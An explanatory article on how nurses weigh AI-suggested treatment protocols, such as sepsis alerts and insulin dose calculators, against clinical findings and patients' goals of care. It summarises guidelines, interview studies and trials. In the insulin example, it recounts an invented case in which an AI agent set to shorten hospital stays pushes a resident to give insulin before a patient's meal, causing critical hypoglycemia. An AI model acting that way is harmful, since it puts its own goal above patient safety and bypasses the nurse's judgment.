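# How nurses decide when to follow an AI-suggested treatment protocol and when to depart from it for a patient's goals of care

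## What is an AI-suggested treatment protocol, and what may a nurse decide about it?

An AI-suggested treatment protocol is a set of treatment steps that hospital software proposes or triggers for a particular patient. The software usually computes only a risk or a dose. People wrote the rest of the protocol, which specifies which tests to run, which drugs to give, how fast, and on whose authority. In American hospitals, the best-known examples are for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A program scans the medical record for signs of sepsis and alerts the nurse on screen, and a timed sequence of blood tests, antibiotics and intravenous fluid begins.

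Nurses are often the first to receive such a suggestion. They are at the bedside, take many of the measurements the software uses, and carry out most of the protocol's steps. But their authority over the suggestion is limited. A registered nurse can examine the patient, question an order, and decline to carry out one that looks unsafe, but usually cannot prescribe an alternative. The patient also has a say, since they may not want a treatment even if it suits their disease.

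### From the record to the bedside

Suppose a man of 80, weighing 60 kg, is on a medical ward with a chest infection. At six in the morning his nurse charts a temperature of 38.6°C and a pulse of 112. An hour later the laboratory posts a high creatinine result, a sign that his kidneys are failing to clear waste. All three figures are in the electronic health record, and software can combine them before anyone opens the chart. Stanford Hospital's record system pulls patient data every 15 minutes and sends risk-score alerts to the care team, according to McKinsey's *Ushering in the next era of frontline nursing with AI*.

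Some programs combine the signs by a fixed rule. Experts choose the signs and cut-offs in advance, and the program only counts how many are met. Northern Light Health's *Possible Adult Sepsis Alerts* (2025), a two-page instruction for nurses in a Maine hospital system, describes an alert that uses such a rule. The alert fires when the chart contains at least one sign of organ dysfunction and at least two of the SIRS criteria, the standard signs of body-wide inflammation (abnormal temperature, pulse, breathing rate or white blood cell count). The man in the example would probably set it off.

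Other programs use a learned model. Developers fit it to the records of many past patients, and its output is a probability, say a 30% chance of sepsis. The hospital picks the probability at which an alert fires; a lower threshold catches more true cases but produces more false alarms. Wells and Park (2026), in *AI Comes for Nursing*, a report for the AI Now Institute, count only learned models as AI and leave out long-standing point scores such as the Modified Early Warning Score. Nurses see much the same message from either kind of program, but the kind affects what they can check. They can trace a fixed rule's alert to particular readings, which Northern Light's nurses can open in a flowsheet, while a learned model's score may come with little explanation.

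Either way, the AI often only makes the prediction, and people decide in advance what should happen next. *Artificial Intelligence Technologies Supporting Nurses' Clinical Decision-Making* (Mikkonen, Tuunainen and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from a Canadian medical ward, where staff typed in a patient's data and the software returned a color. Green meant the patient was stable. Yellow directed the user to order a first level of investigations, and red to order a second level as well and contact senior medical staff urgently. The hospital team had chosen the steps for each color. Hospitals write much of this guidance themselves, so two hospitals with the same software may expect different things of a nurse. CDC's *Hospital Sepsis Program Core Elements*, for example, advises hospitals with new sepsis programs to review their own screening processes, treatment guidelines and order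 sets.

Northern Light expects a nurse who receives the alert to notify the provider (the physician or other prescriber in charge) "to receive direction on patient care" and to document having done so. Clicking a red X clears the message, and no new sepsis alert fires on that patient for 48 hours unless the condition progresses to shock. The sheet does not include an instruction for the nurse to start antibiotics or fluid in response to the alert. The nurse had a larger role at a Dignity Health emergency room in Henderson, Nevada, where the hospital's protocol called for the nurse to begin treatment immediately once the computer had flagged a newly arrived patient, according to Indianapolis Business Journal's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back*.

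### The sepsis bundle

Most sepsis alerts prompt clinicians to start a bundle, a short list of treatment steps to complete together within a set time. Two versions matter in American hospitals. The Society of Critical Care Medicine (SCCM) publishes the professional version, the hour-1 bundle, in its *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines*; the wording here dates from 2019. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) introduced the official version, a quality measure called SEP-1, in 2015, and Healio's *Changes to SEP-1 sepsis management bundle spark concern among experts* (2023) gives its deadlines.

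| Step | Hour-1 bundle | SEP-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Measure lactate | Yes; again if the first result is above 2 mmol/L | Within 3 hours; again within 6 if the first result is elevated |
| Draw blood cultures | Before antibiotics | Within 3 hours |
| Give broad-spectrum antibiotics | Yes | Within 3 hours |
| Give 30 mL/kg of crystalloid fluid | Begin rapidly if blood pressure is low or lactate is 4 mmol/L or more | Within 3 hours, if there is low blood pressure or lactic acidosis |
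| Start vasopressors | If pressure stays low during or after fluid, to hold mean arterial pressure at 65 mm Hg or more | Within 6 hours, for septic shock |
| Reassess fluid volume and circulation | Not listed | Within 6 hours, for septic shock |

Lactate is an acid that builds up in the blood when tissues run short of oxygen. Crystalloid is a salt solution, and vasopressors are drugs that tighten the blood vessels to raise blood pressure. The steps in the hour-1 bundle should ideally begin within an hour of someone recognizing sepsis, though they need not all be finished by then.

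The fluid dose depends on body weight, so at 30 mL/kg the 60 kg man would receive 1,800 mL and an 80 kg person 2,400 mL. These are large volumes for a patient whose heart or kidneys already handle fluid poorly.

CMS scores SEP-1 all or nothing, so a hospital that misses one required step fails the measure for that patient. At first, hospitals only had to report their results. The measure was still in force in 2026. Quality Reporting Center's *SEP-1 Webinar* (2026) covered the latest version and was also addressed to hospitals in Medicare's value-based purchasing program, which ties payment to performance.

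### Three kinds of tool

Risk alerts like those described above are the most common kind. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, a federal brief on a survey of American hospitals, reports that 71% had predictive AI in their record systems in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier. Of the hospitals that used it, about 92% did so to predict the course or risks of inpatients, and about 45%, or roughly a third of all hospitals, did so to recommend treatments. Predictive AI was present in 86% of hospitals in multi-hospital systems but only 37% of independent ones. Sepsis prediction is among the most familiar uses. According to Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, hospitals across the country adopted the sepsis algorithm of Epic, a large supplier of record systems, though later evaluations found it less accurate than marketed.

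A dose calculator comes closer to treatment because it outputs an amount of a drug. The standard example is an insulin drip. A prescriber orders the infusion and a target range for blood sugar. The nurse measures the patient's glucose and enters it, and the program returns a rate and a time for the next measurement. The nurse confirms the rate before setting the pump. One long-used formula subtracts 60 from the glucose reading in mg/dL and multiplies the result by a small factor, often 0.02 initially. A reading of 260 gives (260 − 60) × 0.02, or 4 units an hour. If the glucose then falls too slowly, the program raises the factor. Many hospitals use such calculators routinely, and many of the calculators use simple arithmetic like this, with no learned model. Brydges, in *Artificial Intelligence in Nursing Practice*, describes related software that checks prescriptions against a patient's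 allergies and current medicines.

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write a treatment suggestion in ordinary sentences. Hospitals have so far used them mostly for clerical work. Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025* reported that 31.5% of surveyed hospitals had generative AI in the record system. The American Hospital Association's *AI Advances to Reduce Burden on Nurses Get a Fresh Look* (2025) describes pilots in which the software drafts chart entries from a recorded conversation and the nurse reviews them before filing.

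Nurses also consult chatbots on their own initiative. EMARKETER's *Nurses' AI use surges, but training and time-savings lag as skepticism remains* reports on a 2026 survey of 2,240 American nurses by the recruitment company Incredible Health, in which 44% used AI, up from 15% the year before. They most often used general chatbots. The most common uses were charting and patient education, at 37% each, while clinical decision support was at 13%. Estimates of overall use vary widely, probably because the surveys count different things as AI. In McKinsey's survey of more than 500 nurses, only 23% reported no use.

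In 2026, risk alerts and dose calculators are routine in hospitals, but a language model that recommends a course of treatment is still something most nurses have to seek out. That may soon change. Wells and Park open their report with a composite night shift, drawn from real nurses' experiences, in which a nurse is already checking AI-generated orders for errors.

### What a nurse may decide

In the United States, each state's nurse practice act limits what a registered nurse may do, and hospital policy often adds restrictions. Within those limits, nurses can assess a patient without anyone's permission. They can retake a blood pressure by hand, listen to the lungs, review the night's notes and judge whether the reading that set off the alert was real. They can also check on the patient more often, call for help, and hold a treatment for the few minutes it takes to ask about it.

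A standing order widens this authority by letting a nurse start listed treatments when a patient meets stated criteria. Prescribers and hospital leaders approve it in advance. Medicare allows such orders if the medical staff and the heads of nursing and pharmacy have approved them, they follow recognized guidelines, and a practitioner responsible for the patient promptly signs each use into the record. A sepsis standing order commonly covers the lactate test and blood cultures, and some hospitals include the first infusion of fluid. The nurse may start only what the order specifies. If it specifies 1,800 mL of fluid, a nurse who thinks 900 mL would be safer needs a new order, although a nurse who sees the patient becoming breathless can stop the infusion while calling for a new order.

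Ordinarily, only a prescriber can choose an antibiotic, start a vasopressor or change a dose. Medicare's sepsis rules apply a similar limit to fluids. According to Quality Reporting Center's *Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock* (2025), a volume below 30 mL/kg is acceptable if a physician, an advanced practice nurse or a physician assistant orders it and records a reason. Acceptable reasons include heart failure, kidney failure, concern about fluid overload and blood pressure that has recovered on less fluid. In one example, the prescriber limits fluid to 1,000 mL for an 80-kg patient with chronic kidney disease, and that volume replaces the usual 2,400 mL. In another, the prescriber doses a 112-kg patient by an ideal body weight of 75 kg, which reduces the volume from 3,360 mL to 2,250 mL. A bedside nurse's own note about heart failure would not satisfy the rule.

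Nurse practitioners are advanced practice nurses with graduate training who can diagnose and prescribe, within the privileges their hospital grants. More than half of the states let them do so without a physician's supervision. A nurse practitioner who judges 1,800 mL to be too much can therefore order less, while a registered nurse would have to persuade a prescriber to do so.

For the man with the chest infection, then, his nurse has several responses available:

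- carry out the steps as given;
- adapt them within the order, for instance by choosing a rate from a range that the prescriber has allowed;
- pause and ask, holding the fluid while checking a doubtful reading or calling the prescriber;
- refuse a step that looks unsafe or that the patient has declined, and report the refusal;
- escalate, which means taking the disagreement to a physician, the charge nurse who runs the shift, or the rapid response team that hospitals keep for patients who are getting worse.

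These often happen together, and a refusal should normally lead to an escalation, since a patient with suspected sepsis still needs a plan. Dismissing, changing or refusing a suggestion is called an override. Nurses remain responsible for what they do when they follow the software.

### Goals of care and the terms around it

Goals of care are the overall aims of treatment that a patient and their clinicians agree on, based on the patient's values and medical situation. For example, one patient may want every available means of staying alive, while another may accept antibiotics on the ward but would rather die than spend weeks on a ventilator.

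Code status is much narrower: it records whether to attempt resuscitation if the patient's heart or breathing stops. Salinas Valley Memorial Hospital's *DNAR 2020* (2020) states the usual default, which is that every patient is "full code" unless the record clearly contains an order not to attempt resuscitation. Such an order does not by itself rule out the sepsis bundle. The order form in Houston Methodist's *1695 HM IP HOSPICE PALLIATIVE CARE* (2024) has a separate entry for limits on treatment when a patient is not in cardiac arrest, and clinicians still provide every medically indicated treatment that the entry does not exclude. Patients who are not dying can also have such limits. Houston Methodist's *Comfort Measures Only 1695 Palliative Care* (2026) gives the example of a Jehovah's Witness who does not accept blood transfusion.

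An advance directive is a document in which people record, while they are able, what care they would want later or who should decide for them, a person known as a surrogate. Under Overlake Hospital's *Advance Care Planning Policy*, a patient uses a durable power of attorney to appoint a surrogate, called a health care agent. If the patient has appointed nobody, state law generally designates a spouse or close relative. The policy also recognizes the POLST, a portable form that turns a seriously ill patient's wishes into medical orders.

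Comfort-focused care aims to relieve symptoms rather than prolong life. The working rule in the University of South Alabama's *Comfort Care* is to discontinue all care that does not promote comfort, unless the patient or family asks for it. Clinicians can use the orders in Houston Methodist's *1695 HM IP Palliative Care* (2021) to stop laboratory draws, bedside glucose checks, imaging and dialysis. A sepsis bundle conflicts with comfort-focused care at its first step, a blood draw, and may well require another draw a few hours later.

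Timing makes the conflict more likely. SCCM's 2021 guidelines recommend discussing goals of care with patients who have sepsis or with their families, and suggest doing so within 72 hours, based on low-certainty evidence. But the bundle is supposed to start within one hour. Unless someone discussed the patient's goals before the illness, the fluid may be running before anyone asks about them. Some alert systems partly account for this. Northern Light Health permanently suppresses its sepsis advisor for patients with a palliative care order set, but this helps only once a prescriber has entered one.

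### Two reasons to depart

A clinical reason to depart from a protocol is that it is wrong or unsafe for this patient's condition. The man may not have sepsis, for example, if his creatinine has been high for years and his pulse is fast because he has just used an inhaler. Or he may have sepsis, but his heart is too weak for 1,800 mL of fluid. These are questions for clinicians, who can settle them by examining him, ordering further tests and reviewing his medical history.

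A nurse can have a goals-based reason to depart from a protocol even when the protocol is medically correct. For example, a sepsis alert may be right and the treatment bundle may give the patient his best chance of surviving the week, but he has told his daughter and his physician that he wants no more treatment of this kind. The evidence for his wishes is not a laboratory result but what he says now, what he has said or signed before, and what his surrogate knows of him. The decision belongs to him or to his surrogate. A more accurate model would reduce false alarms, and so remove some clinical reasons to depart, but even a perfect prediction of sepsis would not show whether the patient wants the treatment.

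Both reasons can apply to the same fluids. In a man with heart failure, 1,800 mL may cause fluid to build up in the lungs and leave him breathless, which he may have specifically asked to be spared. It still helps the nurse to keep the two reasons separate when calling the prescriber, because the first is a reason to ask for a smaller volume or a different drug, and the second is a reason to discuss whether to treat the infection at all.

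## How does a nurse get from the suggestion to a decision?

When the sepsis alert for the man with the chest infection appears, his nurse may have only a few minutes to judge whether he really looks septic, whether 1,800 mL of fluid would be safe for him, and whether he would want the treatment. Many nursing schools teach this kind of thinking with a model from *Thinking Like a Nurse*, a 2006 paper by the American nursing scholar Christine Tanner. Tanner reviewed nearly 200 studies of nurses' judgment and described four steps: noticing, interpreting, responding and reflecting. A suggestion from software can enter at each step, although she did not have AI in mind.

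### The four steps

Noticing is the first sense that something about a patient needs attention. Tanner argued that it depends on the nurse's expectations, which depend on how well the nurse knows this patient and others like him. A nurse who looked after the man yesterday may notice at once that he has stopped joking with the staff. An alert can detect a change before the nurse does, particularly a small one. In *Desired Characteristics of a Clinical Decision Support System for Early Sepsis Recognition* (2022), an interview study at the University of Pennsylvania's hospitals, a nurse recalled an old sepsis screening tool that caught trends "so slight that nursing probably wouldn't think anything of" them. The nurse believed the hospital had dropped it because it went off so often and was not always accurate.

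Alerts can also distract nurses. In Wells and Park's composite night shift, the nurse has just stepped into one patient's room when a remote "virtual nurse" sends her to check on a different patient who is at risk of falling. An alert that names sepsis gives the nurse a diagnosis before she has looked at the patient, which may make other explanations harder to see.

Interpreting means working out what the signs mean. Tanner found that nurses reason analytically, intuitively and through stories, and usually mix the three. For the man, a nurse reasoning analytically might list the possible causes of a fast pulse and compare today's creatinine with last year's. Intuitively, a nurse who has seen many septic patients might sense at once that he is getting worse. The story might come from his daughter, who explains that he used his inhaler just before the pulse reading, or that he has been talking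 about refusing further treatment. The alert adds a hypothesis to the analytic part, sometimes with a probability, but it can't include what the daughter knows unless somebody has charted it. Nurses often first hear a goals-based reason to depart from the protocol in conversations like this.

Responding is the choice among carrying out, adapting, pausing, refusing and escalating, and for nurses it is often a choice about timing. In the talk *Nurse-Driven, Human-Centered AI*, Rossetti (2026), a nurse and informatics researcher at Columbia University, gives an example in which a nurse departs from the schedule of a mealtime insulin protocol to achieve the protocol's purpose. In the protocol's sequence, the nurse checks the patient's glucose, the meal arrives and the nurse gives the insulin. Here the glucose is normal but the meal has not come, so the nurse holds the insulin, which could push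 glucose dangerously low in someone who is not eating. An hour later there is still no meal, and the nurse gives the patient crackers. In the third hour the meal arrives, and the nurse rechecks the glucose, finds it drifting out of range and gives the insulin.

Rossetti then adds an AI agent assigned to shorten hospital stays. In the second hour, it recommends that a resident, a physician in training, give the patient the insulin the protocol calls for. The resident does, and the patient's glucose falls to a critical level. The case is invented, but it illustrates a real weakness in the record, which shows that a dose is overdue but may not show that a meal tray is late.

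Nurses reflect both during care and after it. During care, the man's nurse might watch how he breathes over the first few hundred milliliters of fluid and stop the fluid if he gets worse. Reflecting afterwards is harder with alerts, because the nurse seldom learns whether an alert was right. If the man gets antibiotics and never goes into shock, either the treatment worked or he did not have sepsis. Other people also judge the decision later from the chart, and Rossetti warns developers not to assume that missing data means missed care, or that nurses should follow a protocol exactly as written. She notes that a nurse may have to explain afterwards either why they did not use clinical judgment or why they did not follow the protocol.

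### Novices and experts

How well a nurse manages these steps depends partly on experience. The classic account is Patricia Benner's *From Novice to Expert* (1984). Benner interviewed and observed American nurses, and organized what she learned with a model of skill that the brothers Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus had developed from studies of chess players and pilots. It has five stages:

- a novice follows rules that take no account of context, such as calling the physician whenever systolic blood pressure drops below 90;
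- an advanced beginner has seen enough patients to recognize features that recur;
- a competent nurse, typically with two or three years in the same kind of job, can plan and set priorities;
- a proficient nurse sees the situation as a whole and senses when it is leaving its expected course;
- an expert acts on that grasp directly, and goes back to step-by-step analysis when a case is unfamiliar or the first impression turns out to be wrong.

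An alert tied to a protocol is the kind of rule novices rely on, so it should help them most. Clinicians in the Pennsylvania study thought sepsis alerts would be more useful to novices and to people rotating onto a service where they seldom work. But novices are also the least able to see when a rule does not fit the patient. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023) summarizes earlier experiments in which experienced clinicians often dismissed AI advice whether it was good or bad, while novices relied too much on advice that was wrong. Experience seems to make clinicians less likely to follow bad advice but more likely to dismiss good advice.

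Benner also did not show that experts are usually right, because she worked largely from nurses' own stories, which are good evidence of how expert judgment feels but poor evidence of how often it fails. In *Nurses' Experiences With Artificial Intelligence*, Alanazi, Tawfik and colleagues (2026) surveyed 210 intensive care nurses in six Egyptian hospitals with a questionnaire that scores each nurse from analytic to intuitive. They stress that a more intuitive score does not mean better decisions. The more intuitive nurses reported slightly less missed care, meaning care that nurses omit, delay or leave unfinished (r = −0.178), but the link was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for education, experience and other factors (p = 0.063). Nurses with more years of experience reported more missed care. They may have been more candid or had heavier assignments, but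 a one-time questionnaire cannot establish why. Still, the result does not support the idea that years on the job are enough.

### What nurses report doing

Researchers asked nurses how they treat AI suggestions in several interview studies published in 2026. Chen, Wang and colleagues talked to nurses who used AI tools every day (*Role reconstruction and competency requirements of emergency nurses*). Nicholson, Sloss and colleagues asked about a tool that the nurses did not yet have (*Perception of AI Symptom Models in Oncology Nursing*). Li, Hu and colleagues asked about chatbots (*Intention to Use Large Language Models Among Clinical Nurses in China*). Alanazi and colleagues added interviews to their survey.

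| Study | Nurses interviewed | Tools discussed | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 22 emergency nurses in two Shanghai hospitals | AI triage, monitors with early warnings, handheld devices | October 2025 to January 2026 |
| Nicholson and colleagues | 15 oncology nurses across the United States | A hypothetical program that predicts worsening symptoms | December 2024 and January 2025 |
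| Alanazi and colleagues | 14 intensive care nurses in Egypt | Alerts, risk scores and similar tools, as the nurses described them | December 2024 to February 2025 |
| Li and colleagues | 17 nurses from seven hospitals in Jiangsu and Shanghai | Language models such as DeepSeek and ChatGPT | January to March 2026 |

Most of the Shanghai nurses said they check the software's output by hand. One told Chen and colleagues that when the monitoring system flags an abnormal value, the nurse measures it again and decides from the patient's condition whether it is truly abnormal. Another said the triage system had inaccurately assessed a patient with several illnesses, so the nurse set the triage level without it. A third said nurses also have to consider the patient's wishes and respect their choices.

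For a sepsis alert, such a check can be very quick when the cause is obvious to anyone in the room. A nurse in the Pennsylvania study complained of alerts that fire at every small change in heart rate, and gave the example of a patient whose pulse reaches 120 while getting out of bed for the first time in two weeks.

In Nicholson and colleagues' study, the American oncology nurses wanted to know what had set the alert off. One also wanted to see the patient's earlier trend, which would show, for example, whether a high creatinine was new or years old. Another wondered what she would do with a prediction of fever in a patient with no symptoms of infection. All 15 nurses agreed that earlier warning would help, but only 10 expected the model to help them manage symptoms better.

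The nurses who spoke to Li and colleagues were open to using language models for documentation, looking things up and teaching, but did not want them to replace a nurse's clinical judgment or conversations with patients.

A registered nurse who disagrees with a suggestion often has to consult a colleague, because changing the order usually requires a prescriber. Clinicians in the Pennsylvania study thought alerts were less useful for nurses because nurses do not enter orders. Similarly, a Shanghai nurse told Chen and colleagues that the triage system made the nurse feel more like a doctor, but without a doctor's authority when it came to taking responsibility. How easily a nurse can raise a doubt also depends on the team.

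All of this is what nurses say they do, and nobody observed them doing it. Nurses know they are supposed to check, and those in Shanghai may have found it harder to admit skipping a check because head nurses helped recruit the participants. The evidence on nurses and AI relies heavily on studies of this kind. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Developing a Future‐Ready Nursing Workforce* (Shaleah, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies, of which 15 were cross-sectional, 11 were qualitative, and only two were randomized or quasi-experimental. Unflattering admissions are perhaps more believable. One of the nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the Pennsylvania study admitted dismissing sepsis pop-ups countless times just to get them off the screen.

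### Accepting part of a recommendation

Sivaraman and colleagues came closer to observing decisions as clinicians made them. They asked 24 intensive care clinicians to think aloud while choosing treatment for four real patients with sepsis, whose records came from a research database. Fifteen were attending physicians, three were physicians in specialist training, and six were advanced practice providers, a group that includes nurse practitioners. The researchers did not recruit bedside nurses because they wanted people who make treatment decisions.

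The advice came from a version of the AI Clinician, a research model. The team trained it on the records of 18,143 patients with sepsis, using vital signs, laboratory values and similar data to sort the patients' conditions into 750 possible states. For each state, the model estimates which of 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and vasopressor gives the best chance of survival, and it makes a new recommendation every four hours. Researchers cannot be certain that its recommendations are right, because they cannot observe what would have happened to past patients under different treatment. The team chose moments when the model's recommendation differed from what most clinicians had done. Each participant decided one case without the AI and three with it.

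Participants chose the same treatment as the AI about 42% of the time when they could see its advice, and 33% of the time when they could not. This small average difference combines four patterns of behavior. Seven participants ignored the advice in every case. Three accepted either all of the advice or none of it, and tended to accept it when they were unsure. Two accepted at least part of it every time. The remaining twelve did what the researchers call negotiating. They might accept the fluid but not the vasopressor, keep the treatment but change the dose, or agree with the vasopressor but try fluid for a couple of hours first. Even among these twelve, the advice did not change half of the decisions.

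The study is also relevant to the oncology nurses' wish to know why an alert has fired. Participants found the AI more useful, and felt more confident, when they could see which variables had contributed most to its assessment of the patient, but they did not agree with it any more often. One physician was puzzled that the chart gave weight to a kidney measurement rather than to the pressure in the large veins, and spent extra effort guessing the basis for the recommendation. Everyone saw the displays in the same order, from least to most explanation, so familiarity may account for some of the difference in ratings.

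Eleven of the 24 said they would want more information from the bedside before acting. They mentioned using ultrasound or raising the patient's legs to see whether the circulation responded. One said a clinician could get one or two pieces of data this way that were better than anything the algorithm had. The Shanghai nurses described the same instinct but had less authority to act on it.

The later interview studies also cover bedside nurses, and Chen and colleagues' study covers tools in daily use on real patients. A registered nurse has less room to negotiate than a physician, but can delay a step, as with the insulin, or do part of the protocol while asking about the rest. Sivaraman and colleagues recorded individual decisions, but the later studies did not, so they cannot show how often nurses accept only part of a suggestion.

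### What a nurse's worry adds

Going to the bedside is worth the time if the nurse can learn something there that the software lacks. The nurse may notice a particular fact, such as a missing meal tray, or come away with a general worry that the patient is in trouble. In a 2015 review in *Critical Care*, Gooske Douw and colleagues sorted the signs behind this worry into ten groups. These include changes in breathing, agitation, pain, and a patient saying he does not feel well, but also a sense of knowing that the nurse cannot explain.

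When nurses are worried about a patient, they change how they take and record measurements, according to CU Anschutz's *Nurses Power AI Model to Improve Care of Hospitalized Patients*. A nurse might take a blood pressure at two in the morning when none is due, or add a comment beside a reading. Colleagues rarely look at these entries, according to *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors*, and electronic records have no good equivalent of the colored sheet that nurses could once put at the front of a worrying patient's paper chart.

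Rossetti and her colleagues developed the CONCERN Early Warning System, which turns these traces into a risk score. Its model learned which charting patterns tend to come before a patient gets worse, especially entries that nurses make more often than usual or at unusual times. Routine charting required for every patient contributes little because it varies too little between patients. If two patients both have a blood pressure of 118/70, but a nurse has taken three unscheduled readings from one of them since midnight, that patient's score may rise even though the readings are normal. CONCERN updates the score every hour and shows it to the whole care team as green, yellow or red, according to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*.

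Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues tested the system in a randomized trial, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. They randomly assigned 37 hospital units to use CONCERN and 37 to continue with usual care. The units belonged to four hospitals in two health systems. The trial ran from October 2020 to October 2022 and covered 60,893 hospital stays, 33,024 of them in the CONCERN units. Columbia University's *CONCERN Early Warning System (EWS)* lists the main outcomes as death in hospital and length of stay.

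The risk of death was 35.6% lower in the CONCERN units, after adjustment for differences between the groups, and stays were 11.2% shorter. Few patients died in either group, so the absolute difference was small. NEJM Journal Watch gives death rates of 0.55% with CONCERN and 0.95% without, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. The risk of sepsis was 7.5% lower, but that finding deserves less weight because the abstract of the trial's protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, does not name sepsis as an outcome. Unplanned transfers to intensive care were about 25% more likely in the CONCERN units. That could be a harm, but Rossetti presents it as a benefit because it may mean that staff moved deteriorating patients in time.

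She supports this reading with a smaller analysis of patients in the CONCERN units who had an unplanned transfer to intensive care before doctors confirmed sepsis. In 54 of them, the score had risen during the 48 hours before the transfer. Each additional hour between the rise and the transfer was associated with 28% higher odds of death, and every patient who died had waited at least 36 hours. The 28% figure is very uncertain because there were so few patients and they were not randomly assigned to early or late transfer.

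The trial is strong evidence that showing nurses' concern to the whole team can save lives. It is weaker evidence that nurses' worry adds information beyond vital signs, because it compared CONCERN with usual care, not with an equally visible score built from vital signs alone. Some of CONCERN's benefit could come from getting nurses and physicians to talk about the same patient. Rossetti is a named inventor on a patent application for the technology, so an independent trial would be valuable.

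Newer studies try to separate the two sources of information. Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features*, put clinical data and signs of nurse concern into the same prediction models. *Data vs. Intuition* describes a more direct approach. Whenever eCART, a machine-learning score, rated a ward patient as high risk, the nurse recorded an impression of the patient, and the researchers examined whether that impression improved on the score.

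The CONCERN trial offers no direct guidance for patients with limits on treatment, because it excluded people in palliative care and anyone with orders for comfort care or against resuscitation or intubation. Nurses may well also watch dying patients more closely to keep them comfortable, and a rising score would then mean something different.

A system like this also depends on nurses continuing to act on their own worry. If a nurse trusts a green score and skips the extra blood pressure reading, the model loses the signal it needs to turn the score yellow. In the opinion piece *AI is making nurses second-guess their expertise*, Nogueira and Gleason argue that AI tools are already eroding nurses' confidence in what they know. Such a loss of confidence would also damage CONCERN's input data.

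### Hidden low oxygen and the limits of intuition

A nurse's worry could matter most when a measurement is wrong. A pulse oximeter, which clips onto a patient's finger, estimates blood oxygen by shining light through the skin, and it sometimes gives a reassuring number when the true level is low. *Inferential Validity of Digital Health Measures* (2026) reports how often the device read 90% or more while the oxygen saturation of arterial blood was below 90%. This happened in 18.9% of observations for people with dark skin, about three times the rate for people with light skin (6.6%) or a medium skin tone (6.2%). A risk score that uses the oximeter reading takes in the same error. A nurse may still see that the patient is restless or breathing fast, and can ask the prescriber for an arterial blood test to check the true level. Gleason, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Does nurse use of a standardized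 flowsheet to document communication*, used hospital records to examine whether the form on which nurses log their messages to prescribers could help detect oximeter failures.

But even under ideal conditions, skilled observers cannot consistently recognize low oxygen until saturation falls below 80%, according to *Pulse oximetry*, a summary in the US government's data catalog. It describes a study of more than 14,000 emergency patients in Los Angeles, in which physicians received the oximeter reading only after their first assessment. They most often changed their tests or treatment when the reading was around 89%. They made fewer changes at lower readings, probably because they had already noticed that something was wrong. So between roughly 80% and 90%, a patient can be short of oxygen without looking it, and even an imperfect oximeter is better at detecting this than observation alone.

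Intuition also depends on knowing the patient and having seen him recently. A nurse who first met the man with the chest infection this morning does not know how he usually looks, and a nurse with too many patients may not have been in his room for hours. A lack of worry is therefore weaker evidence than worry. Unease is reason enough to measure again and call the prescriber, even when the screen shows nothing. If the alert has fired, a nurse who feels no unease still needs to recheck his pulse, breathing and blood pressure before dismissing it.

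## When does following the protocol serve the patient better?

A nurse who doubts a suggestion has good reason to check it, but either the nurse or the software may still be wrong afterward. Insulin dosing allows the fairest comparison between the two, because a glucose reading shows within hours whether the last dose was about right, and because researchers have randomly assigned patients either to an insulin program or to nurses working without one.

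### Insulin by software or by judgment

In intensive care, a patient's need for insulin can change within hours because of illness, feeding or drugs such as steroids. Too little insulin leaves glucose high, and too much can cause severe hypoglycemia, a glucose level low enough to injure the brain. The nurse must decide how fast to run the insulin infusion and when to test glucose again.

*Software-guided versus nurse-directed blood glucose control in critically ill patients* (Dubois, Van Herpe and colleagues, 2017) reports LOGIC-2, a trial of 1,550 adults in intensive care at three Belgian and Dutch hospitals. For 777 of them, a program called LOGIC-Insulin recommended an insulin infusion rate and a time for the next glucose test, based on earlier readings and doses, nutrition and steroid treatment. The nurse confirmed or overruled the advice. For the other 773, nurses made both decisions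 themselves under their hospital's written guidelines. Within each hospital, both groups had the same glucose target, 80–110 mg/dL in Leuven and Hasselt and 90–145 mg/dL in Amsterdam.

| Outcome | Software-guided | Nurse-directed |
|---|---|---|
| Time in target range (median) | 67.0% | 47.1% |
| Mean glucose | 111 mg/dL | 119 mg/dL |
| Patients with a reading below 70 mg/dL | 19.2% | 22.4% |
| Patients with a reading below 40 mg/dL | 0.9% | 1.2% |
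| Average time between tests | 2.3 hours | 3.0 hours |
| Deaths within 90 days | 11.5% | 11.7% |

The software kept patients in range for about 20 percentage points more of the time. The differences in how many patients had dangerously low readings and how many died were small enough to be chance.

Nurses working without the software mostly erred on the high side. Average glucose in the nurse-directed group was 123 mg/dL in Hasselt and 150 mg/dL in Amsterdam, both above the target range. This bias is understandable, since a severe low is an emergency and a slightly high reading is not. The software's advantage was much smaller in Leuven, where the nurses had long experience of tight glucose control and the developers had modeled the program on local practice. On the trial's main score, which penalizes readings outside the target range, the software group did better by 3.6 points in Leuven,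 10.1 in Hasselt and 15.1 in Amsterdam. Much of the program's value may therefore come from bringing an expert unit's habits to units with less practice.

Part of the advantage may also come from extra testing, which nurses could do without the software. Patients in the software group had about ten glucose tests a day, compared with eight in the other group. But the same nurse might care for patients in both groups and pick up habits from the program, which would make the measured difference too small. Two of the trial's authors, Greet Van den Berghe and Bart De Moor, are also named on a patent application for an automatic infusion system of this type.

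Nurses changed the program's recommended rate by at least 1 unit an hour on 147 occasions, or 0.7% of the time. Dubois and colleagues considered only 14 of these changes justified, and only two of the 14 were made to avoid a low glucose. This suggests that the nurses were not good at spotting the program's mistakes. But the article does not explain who judged the changes or by what standard, and it does not report what happened to the patients after the other 133, so the unjustified changes may have done no harm.

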